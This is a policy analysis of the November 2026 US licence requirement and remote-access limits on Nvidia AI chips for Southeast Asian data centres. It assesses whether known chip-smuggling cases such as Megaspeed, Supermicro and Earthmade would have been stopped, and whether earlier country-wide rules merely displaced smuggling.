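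Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies with "significant" computing power before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so. The 90-day period applies only to these existing arrangements, although The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* describes all the measures as starting after 90 days. Operators have to obtain the licence by the deadline, so a slow decision by BIS could leave them in breach through no fault of their own. An executive at one cloud provider said nobody knew how to apply, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report.

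American ownership helps with the first control but not the second, which has no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad. For a data centre in Johor, the two controls and the older headquarters rule work together like this:

| Owner of the data centre | Computing power for Chinese companies | What a new shipment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | up to 12 million TPP | a licence, because it is going to Malaysia |
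| Malaysian | more than 12 million TPP | a licence under both controls |
| American | up to 12 million TPP | a monthly report and no licence |
| American | more than 12 million TPP | a monthly report, and a licence because of the renting |
| Chinese | any amount | a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse for the most powerful chips |

### The gap inside the United States

McGuire's main objection is that the limit on renting does not cover data centres in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country. McGuire predicts that Chinese companies will move their computing from Johor to Northern Virginia, where many American data centres are, until the Commerce Department closes the gap. He thinks the department already has the authority to do so.

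Chinese companies have rented chips in the United States before. Kasanmascheff reports in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that ByteDance used Nvidia chips belonging to the American cloud company Oracle. The Straits Times doubts that the largest American cloud companies will want much more of this business, particularly from Chinese firms that compete with them. Smaller operators with empty racks may be less cautious.

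A lot of computing power is at stake. Loizos reports in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote data centres such as those in Southeast Asia supply about 24% of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk puts the share from rented foreign computing at two-fifths.

The gap may also reduce Chinese demand for smuggled chips, since some customers can rent chips instead. Chips in Virginia also remain within reach of US courts.

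### What suppliers and buyers have done since

Nvidia's reported response went further than the rule. Three people told the Financial Times that in late November Nvidia's manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. They did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment to the newspaper. Loizos summarises a Wall Street Journal report that describes a pause of unspecified length while Nvidia checks whether its partners in the region meet US requirements. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Indian Defense News, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said there was a way to release the held shipments eventually. None of these reports mentions Brazil.

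A general halt also affects projects that serve American companies. Firmus Grid, a cloud company that Nvidia has invested in, is planning two data centres in Malaysia to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. CNA reports that cloud companies in the region need licences unless they are American-owned, so Firmus may need them even though these customers are American.

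While the halt lasts, it will be hard to tell what the licence requirement itself achieves. Nobody in the country, including front companies, can buy new Nvidia servers through these partners, so any early fall in smuggling could come from the halt. It would not show that BIS can recognise an application from a front company.

Other sellers are also being stricter than the rule requires. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Since the rule came out, sellers have warned smaller cloud companies that they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. The rule lets a data centre rent 757 H100s to Chinese customers, but a supplier that relies on this has to trust the data centre's count, so the sellers'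 caution makes sense.

Sellers are now looking for other buyers for chips intended for Chinese tenants. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the announcement, and Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributes the surge directly to the rule, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Asian data centres have also been trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index kept by the start-up Liquid Compute, in which the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The rule had been in force for only five days by then, so some of the 7% fall may have had other causes, and the price was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

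It is too early to know whether smuggling has fallen. Dealers in Shenzhen were still offering B300 servers in late November, but those servers could easily have left the transit countries before the rule took effect. No approval or refusal under the new requirement is publicly known as of early December, though BIS normally keeps its licensing decisions confidential.

### Government reactions and the cost to the region

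Malaysia has promised to comply. Amir said on 25 November that its trade ministry was in talks with Washington and that he expected the two sides to find common ground. Stan reports that the Malaysian government has also told 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the rule. Singapore said it was studying the details and consulting affected companies, and it has begun talks with the United States about trusted access for companies based in Singapore. There is no known official response from Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

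China condemned the rule and said it would take the necessary steps to protect its interests. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics, a research firm in London, told The Straits Times that Beijing might first appeal directly to President Trump and could then retaliate, for example with tighter controls on critical minerals.

The economic losses estimated so far are modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia. In the bank's worst case, the rule takes 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, assuming that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. For comparison, the government expects growth of 4.8% to 5.3% in 2026.

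CIMB published this forecast on 19 November, before the reports of Nvidia's halt. If the halt lasts well into 2027, more than a quarter of construction could be late, which would exceed the bank's worst case. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 35%. Approval doesn't mean the money has been spent, and much of the investment could still go ahead later or with different tenants.

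Some companies have already lost much more than you would expect from the national figures. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to supply computing power to ByteDance. According to the Financial Times, some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

Nvidia may lose little as long as its chips are scarce. If it cannot ship a B300 to Malaysia, it can sell it to a customer elsewhere. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was still studying the controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. In late November, new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to the Taiwanese newspaper China Times.

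### Will the rule last?

The administration seems divided over the rule. BIS says in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the statement was meant to reassure people that the rule would last, since the Commerce Department has little credibility.

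Gewirtz was less sure about Trump, who seemed unaware of the rule on the day it came out and was about to meet Chinese leaders who wanted it gone. A senior White House official reportedly said that export controls would not be up for negotiation at the Asia-Pacific summit in China from 17 to 19 November. The rule took effect on the summit's last day and was still in force in early December. It has got further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, but Trump could still trade it away in a later deal.

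A court challenge is another risk to the rule, mainly to its limit on renting. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law and that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is therefore unclear. The bill has passed the House and is waiting for the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*.

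The five-country requirement looks more likely to survive a court challenge than the limit on renting, because it controls physical shipments by destination, as BIS has done for AI chips since 2022. A judge could strike down the limit on renting and leave the requirement in place.

Congress is more likely to tighten the rule than to weaken it. Fahy expects the annual defence bill, due in December, to include mandatory chip tracking and further limits on remote access. Democrats will control both chambers from January and may push for more. BIS may also have to correct the rule, because analysts have found several drafting errors, which they blame on haste.

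## Which known schemes would a licence requirement have stopped?

If the November 2026 requirement had been in force since 2023, it would probably have stopped or shrunk several schemes in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers. It would have done less against schemes that started in the United States, where exporters were already lying about the goods or skipping a licence they needed. The two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, are the hardest to judge, because each buyer had a plausible reason to want servers.

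To test a case, we need to know where the declared buyer was, whether the seller was deceived or took part, and whether the sale as declared was legal without a licence. In the table below, "stopped" means the servers never leave the seller. "Slowed" means the smugglers can still get servers but need more time, smaller orders or a better front company. "Easier to prosecute" means the servers may still reach China, but ordinary business records are enough to show an offence.

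| Case | Declared buyer | Seller | Declared sale lawful without a licence? | Step the requirement changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Southeast Asian company | Two insiders allegedly took part | Yes | Sale to the company | Slowed, with much smaller orders |
| Megaspeed | Singapore company with sites in Malaysia and Indonesia | Not accused | Yes, unless the headquarters rule applied | Every purchase | Uncertain |
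| Gigabyte rack | Malaysian company | Says it did not know | Apparently | Sale to the company, and any local resale | Easier to prosecute |
| Singapore fraud cases | Companies in Singapore | Possibly deceived | Yes | Sale in Singapore and shipment to Malaysia | Slowed, easier to prosecute |
| Thai server order | Thai companies | Refused the order | Yes | Sale to the companies | Failed anyway |
| Earthmade | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | Manufacturers allegedly deceived | Yes | Export from California | Stopped in that form |
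| Janford Realtor | Florida company | One supplier allegedly took part | Yes, inside the US | Export to Malaysia or Thailand | Easier to prosecute |
| ALX Solutions | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Unknown | Yes | Export from California | Easier to prosecute |
| Hao Global and related charges | US and third-country customers | Allegedly deceived | Yes | Only exports declared for the five countries | Little change |

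The last column is a judgement about how BIS would have handled licence applications that nobody made. It also assumes that the smugglers would have kept to the same plan, which tends to overstate the rule's effect.

The four schemes that started in the United States make up nearly half the rows but a small part of the volume. Hao Global, Janford and ALX together account for about 3,500 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, or just over 1%. Earthmade came to light too late for the list. If its servers each held eight H100s and cost the same as in its one known order, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips, raising the American share to about 4%. Supermicro, Megaspeed and the two Singapore entries make up 95% of the original list's volume. If the allegations are roughly correct, a requirement aimed at buyers in Southeast Asia therefore targets the right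 place.

### Buyers in Southeast Asia

A licence requirement would have given BIS a chance to stop the Supermicro scheme. Prosecutors say Company-1 could not have stored or used most of the servers it bought, and BIS could have discovered that by asking where the servers would go. But Company-1 may have had good credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, describes the buyer as a government-related entity in Thailand. An official in Washington might well have approved a first order from a company helping with a friendly country's national AI plans.

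BIS would have found it much harder to justify approving $2.5 billion of servers. A small data centre would justify only a small order, so the requirement would probably have limited the scheme's size even if BIS had believed the cover story. It would also have made the rush of April and May 2025 difficult, because a network that has to wait for a licence cannot suddenly increase its orders to beat a deadline. The insiders could have helped Company-1 write a convincing application, but they would have had to do so again for each large increase.

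Too little is known about the buyer of the Gigabyte rack to say whether BIS would have refused a licence. An official with hundreds of larger applications might have quickly approved one for a single sample rack. The requirement would have helped more after the rack turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. If the sale had needed a licence, BIS would already have had the customer's name. Such equipment often passes through several local companies before anyone installs it, and each of those sales would have needed a licence as well.

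The Singapore cases show another advantage of a licence requirement, which is that it matters much less where the servers end up. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating possible fraud in sales of servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the question was whether the servers had stayed there or gone somewhere else, "which we do not know for certain". Under the old US rules, a great deal depended on the answer. Under the new requirement, both the sale in Singapore and the shipment to Malaysia would have needed a licence.

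A licence requirement would have helped least with the Thai order, in which three people allegedly used the names of Thai companies. They tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of them contained restricted chips, according to The Daily Signal. If Nvidia's own checks stopped them, as it told CRN, a seller can sometimes catch a clumsy front company without the government's help. But Nvidia also approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days, so its checks are a poor substitute for a licence when the buyer looks serious.

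Taiwan is not one of the five countries, so the licence requirement would not have covered sales there, including any in the B300 case, in which Taiwan has indicted nine people. It would also have missed the shipments through India that C4ADS identified. Exports of restricted chips to Vietnam, another country in that study, have needed licences since November 2023, but the chips still passed through it.

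### Earthmade: a lie about the destination

Among the schemes that started in the United States, the licence requirement would have been most effective against Earthmade Computer, a server business in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Its owner, Greg Lui, faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The FBI alleges that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

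Prosecutors say Lui and his partners gave manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and freight companies then took the servers on to China. Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

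The money also came from the transit country. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers, so it is odd that these two paid the server supplier.

The false papers worked because a sale to Malaysia needed no licence. If one had been required, the manufacturer would have asked for it when given the same claim. Without a licence or an exemption, the packing list alone would have been evidence of an offence, even if the email about China had never existed.

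The licence requirement would have stopped the scheme as prosecutors describe it, but Lui could have told a different lie. A manufacturer in California needs no export licence to sell servers to a customer in California, so Earthmade could have said that the servers were staying in the United States and exported them later under a false description. Other smugglers have allegedly done this.

### Three schemes that were already hiding the goods

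Janford Realtor was a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say two of its owners and two other people used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. An electronics dealer in Alabama allegedly supplied chips knowing they would be exported illegally. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group completed two exports totalling 400 A100 chips. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

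Probably nobody in this scheme would have applied for a licence. The defendants allegedly knew they needed one for China and never applied. The dealer's sale to a Florida company would not have needed a licence even under the new rule, and in any case he was allegedly part of the conspiracy. The requirement would have affected only the shipment from the United States to Malaysia or Thailand. An honest description of the chips would then have been enough to expose the shipment, so the group would have had to lie about the contents as well as the destination.

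ALX Solutions, the company in the Los Angeles case of August 2025, was allegedly doing that already. Its operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, founded it shortly after the first chip controls. It sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which never paid it. Companies in Hong Kong and China did pay it, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors say ALX put a false label on a shipment of restricted chips in December 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

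The new licence requirement would probably not have stopped ALX. The freight company allegedly disguised the contents of its boxes at a time when sending these chips to a genuine Malaysian buyer needed no licence, and it would have had even more reason to do so under the new requirement. Customs officers would then have seen the same false label and probably let the boxes through. If ALX had applied honestly for a licence, BIS would almost certainly have asked whose chips they were, because a freight company has no use for AI chips.

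The Houston investigation, which prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, offers the weakest support for the requirement. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips in the wider operation, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

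Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's partners allegedly got chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers allegedly said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. At American warehouses, Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

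The new requirement would have made it riskier for the straw purchasers to name a customer in Malaysia or Thailand. It would not have affected those who named an American customer, or helped an inspector who believed the box held ordinary computer parts. Stopping this scheme would have required opening the boxes or checking whether the American customers existed.

### What another licence adds when smugglers ignore the first

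All four exporters allegedly broke the licence requirement for China. A second requirement, covering countries such as Malaysia, could still be useful because of the honest companies that smugglers deal with. A manufacturer, bank or freight company usually cannot tell whether servers bound for Kuala Lumpur will continue to Shenzhen, but it can ask to see a licence for Kuala Lumpur. The requirement therefore helps when smugglers need an honest company to handle a correctly described shipment, as Earthmade allegedly did. It adds little when every outsider thinks the goods are something else or are staying in the United States.

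A licence requirement would also give prosecutors a simpler case. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracking chips by radio, points out that investigators in the two California cases had to reconstruct the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. If exports to Malaysia had required a licence, investigators could have stopped tracing the chips at the first border. That might have let them act sooner and seize more of the later shipments, though someone would still have had to notice the first one.

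The exemption for American-owned buyers could reduce this benefit, because each of the four schemes already had an American company. Earthmade could have claimed that its servers were for its own new branch in Kuala Lumpur, and as the exporter it would probably have filed the monthly report itself. Prosecutors could have used this false claim as evidence, but BIS would have received it only after the servers had left.

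### Megaspeed's rise

Megaspeed was a real data-centre company. After Alice Huang took over the business in 2023, Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. It got many of its servers through Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

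By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Thairath Online, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says the figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and that more than half of the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

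A gap like this can have innocent explanations. New servers can spend months in a warehouse while a data centre is being finished, and customs records can include machines bought for someone else. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses. Nobody outside Nvidia has been able to check the later claim. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but US officials suspected that some of its chips had gone to China.

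Contracts revealed in December 2026 suggest that the business was larger than the customs data showed. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of 110 contracts, orders, advances and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems, linked to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Another document records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The documents do not show that anyone shipped the equipment to China or that Chinese companies used it remotely. Alibaba disputes the allegations about its subsidiary.

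Megaspeed also has links to the Shanghai data centre where the Gigabyte rack turned up. In 2024 it used an image of that project when describing its largest data centre to investors, without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack as security for a loan, says it provides services to Megaspeed and that the relationship is ordinary business. Another company at the site received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis". Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent hardware there.

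### An investigation that stalled

The Commerce and Justice departments published their version of events in mid-November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out. With one addition from press reports, it runs as follows:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity. Late in the year, BIS inspects a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and comes away more concerned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.
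- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singapore officials carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang. Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list.
- Later: the Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the time of the statement.

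The statement doesn't explain why so little happened afterwards. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, cites The New York Times as reporting that the Justice Department at some point asked the Commerce agents to pause their work. Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted those agents in August 2025, after they declined to meet him, and said a senior Commerce official had led him to expect a conversation. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. Singapore, meanwhile, kept Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case said Washington gave little help.

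Nvidia's ban may not have stopped the supply either. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Nvidia sells mostly through distributors and server makers, so its chips can still reach a company it refuses to deal with. An Entity List designation would have bound those sellers too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the designation for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell also accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings.

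BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms, including Apex, on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

McGuire objected that the listing left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List entry to many more goods made abroad with American technology. Since Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, he thought the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply. BIS disagrees, and its spokesman says sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever the chip is made (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS seems to have the better argument, because a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction worldwide.

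The country-wide requirement had taken effect four days earlier, so Megaspeed already needed a licence for deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that, because of the listing, BIS now presumes refusal of Megaspeed's applications instead of judging them individually. The listing also applies to Megaspeed in countries that the November rule does not cover.

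### Would BIS have given Megaspeed a licence?

In 2023, BIS would have had good reasons to refuse a licence for chip exports to Megaspeed. The company had only just taken its new name, had come out of a Chinese gaming business and wanted far more chips than a newcomer normally would. C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as a web of people who may have ties to China. A cautious official could have refused the licence or approved only a small first order.

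By 2025, Megaspeed's application would have looked much better. The company could have shown officials data centres in operation, thousands of installed servers and large customers. Renting to Alibaba would not by itself have counted against it, because such rentals were generally thought to be lawful then. Nvidia, which knew the company well, was saying it had found no diversion.

A company with real data centres is the hardest case for licensing. A front company has to invent a building, a power supply and a use for the servers, and an official may catch any of these lies. A real operator that diverts part of its stock can answer questions about all three truthfully. Suppose it buys 10,000 chips, installs 6,300 and sends the rest to China. The leases are genuine, the electricity bills are high and a visitor sees rows of running machines. Only someone who knows how many chips the company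 bought and counts those left will discover that 3,700 are missing.

Licensing would make half of that comparison easier, because BIS would know how many chips every seller had permission to deliver, including sellers that Nvidia might not know about. BIS would still have to count the chips on site. If it had licensed Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in batches of 10,000 and demanded a full count before each new batch, the company could have lost track of about 10,000 chips before its supply stopped, instead of 50,000. This would have required 13 counts across sites in at least two countries. BIS would also have had to decide how long a company could reasonably keep servers in storage, because even an honest operator would come up short in some counts.

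Megaspeed could keep buying chips while officials disagreed about whether to list it. A licence requirement would have blocked its purchases until Commerce approved them, and the same dispute might have left its applications unanswered. This may be the strongest reason to think the requirement would have reduced Megaspeed's purchases. But Commerce, which had resisted listing the company, would also have handled the applications and might have approved them.

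The limit on renting in the same rule would have affected Megaspeed more. If its sites were linked, renting Alibaba less than 1% of the chips Nvidia counted would have exceeded the limit, even if all of them had been H100s. Without its Chinese customers, Megaspeed would have lost much of its reason for importing so many chips, and an application for 136,000 would have been hard to explain. But if Nvidia's later count is right, there was little or no smuggling to stop, and the two controls would mainly have shut down a rental business that the United States tolerated at the time.

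### These are the networks that were caught

The cases in the table are a poor sample of smuggling as a whole. The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and none of them is identified as a Megaspeed defendant. Many of the alleged smugglers were careless. One told a Malaysian official in writing that the servers had gone to China, another group bought chips through a property company that did no property business, and ALX took payment directly from China. BIS would have had a fair chance of rejecting licence applications from people like these. Networks that have avoided attention are probably better at looking legitimate, and so more likely to get a licence. The table therefore makes the requirement look more effective than it would be.

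Another bias works the other way, because schemes that begin in the United States are probably over-represented. American prosecutors find it easiest to build cases against people there, where they can search an office, seize phones and get bank records. The licence requirement adds least against these schemes. A network whose buyer, seller and warehouse are all in Southeast Asia is harder for prosecutors to reach, but it has to get its servers through the kind of sale that now needs a licence.

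It is impossible to say which bias is larger, because most smuggling has probably never been detected.

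## Did smuggling stop or move under earlier country-wide rules?

Earlier country-wide rules cut direct sales to the countries they covered, but some of the goods then reached the same buyers by other routes. Nobody has measured how much of the AI chip trade shifted this way. Economists have measured the shift for Western sanctions on Russia, where trade through other countries replaced about half of the lost imports.

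Displacement, the movement of smuggling to another country or method when a rule makes one route harder, is difficult to detect in the chip trade. Investigators would find fewer cases in Malaysia whether a rule stopped the smugglers there or sent them to India. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing the total smuggled into China, and the top of Epoch AI's range for that total is more than five times the bottom. Demand for AI chips was also growing fast throughout, so smuggling could have risen even under a rule that worked.

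### The 2022 ban on China and Hong Kong

The October 2022 licence requirement ended lawful sales of Nvidia's best chips to China and Hong Kong, but smuggling seems to have stayed small for about a year. According to Epoch AI, a CNAS analysis in late 2023 suggested that the volume was still relatively low. Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers while they could still lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which BIS restricted in October 2023.

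Taiwan's export figures fit this timing. Taiwan exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The steep climb began in December 2023, shortly after BIS tightened its rules and more than a year after the original ban. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $4.88 billion of GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025.

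These figures are rough because the Taiwanese agency that publishes the export data puts cheap laptops and AI servers under one customs heading. The two outlets also disagree about exports in March 2025 ($1.87 billion or $2.4 billion) and March 2024 ($402 million or $161 million), although both cite that agency. By either outlet's numbers, exports grew more than fourfold in a year.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries in the November 2026 rule took "all the demand that was previously going to China". The Malaysian figures support a large shift, but they don't show whose demand it was. McGuire also ranks the four countries among the top eight chip importers relative to GDP, but a small economy can rank high on that measure with a few big data centres.

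Singapore's role is especially hard to judge. Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the AEI paper on lithography, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. But TrendForce notes that Nvidia reports revenue by billing location, and many chips billed to Singapore go straight to other countries.

Much of the shift to Southeast Asia also involved no smuggling. Data centres there have rented more and more computing power to Chinese customers since October 2022, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Malaysia alone has approved about RM385.7 billion of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026), and these projects need servers.

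For the same reason, a Chinese company's use of banned chips doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that Fedasiuk cites.

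As a rough comparison, the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 equals 28% of the value of the GPUs Malaysia had imported by April 2025, and would be a smaller share of its imports for the full two years. So even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled chips, most of the hardware either stayed in Malaysia or left in a way that wouldn't show up in these records, such as through Hong Kong or under a false description.

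The Malaysian government cannot answer the question either. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The ban on chip exports has covered Hong Kong from the start, so the city is a useful test of how a ban affects intermediaries. Companies there still paid ALX for its shipments, put money into the Houston-area scheme and received chips that came through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. But none of the known schemes examined earlier had a declared buyer in Hong Kong. A server maker can see from a Hong Kong address that the sale needs a licence, so a broker there has to find someone elsewhere to place the order.

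A licence requirement for Malaysia could put brokers in Kuala Lumpur in much the same position as Hong Kong's intermediaries. They could still supply money and contacts, but without a licence they would need a partner in a third country to buy the servers. That partner would want a share of the profit and could become a witness. Needing one would be a real obstacle, though the intermediaries in Hong Kong have evidently got round it.

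### The October 2023 requirement for the Gulf states and Vietnam

The closest precedent for the November 2026 requirement is the one BIS announced in October 2023, because it also applied to countries that chips might pass through. Mondaq reports that BIS had seen Chinese entities using third countries to divert or access restricted items. The 2023 requirement extended to the Gulf states, Vietnam and others, mostly with a presumption of approval.

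There is no known measure of diversion through these countries before and after the rule, so the evidence is indirect. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, told CNA that in most reported cases from the past two years, the chips or computing power that reached Chinese companies had passed through Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's sites were in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the buyer in the Supermicro case was reportedly Thai. The 2023 rule did not require a licence for chip exports to any of those three countries. The climb in Malaysia's imports also began within weeks of the rule taking effect.

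One would expect this pattern if the requirement had driven smugglers away from the Gulf and Vietnam, but it could have other causes. The same package of rules ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to seek chips abroad. Singapore and Malaysia already had busy ports, electronics traders and a growing data-centre industry. There may also never have been much smuggling through the Gulf to displace.

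Monthly chip import data for the Gulf states and Vietnam would help show whether buyers moved from there to Malaysia. If they did, imports in the covered countries should have dropped at about the time Malaysia's began to rise. If imports in the covered countries kept rising too, general growth in AI would better explain Malaysia's increase, though a small smuggling trade could still have moved without noticeably changing the totals.

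The licence requirement did not end smuggling through Vietnam, although C4ADS traced only $13.4 million in shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia combined. The flow through Vietnam may have stayed small because of the requirement or because smugglers had easier options in neighbouring countries. If the second explanation is right, extending the requirement to those countries could make Vietnam more attractive again. A front company in Vietnam would have an advantage over one in Malaysia, since BIS presumes approval of licence applications for Vietnam.

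### The rush before May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports to Malaysia from 15 May. The government dropped the rule in May, but buyers had already had four months to prepare.

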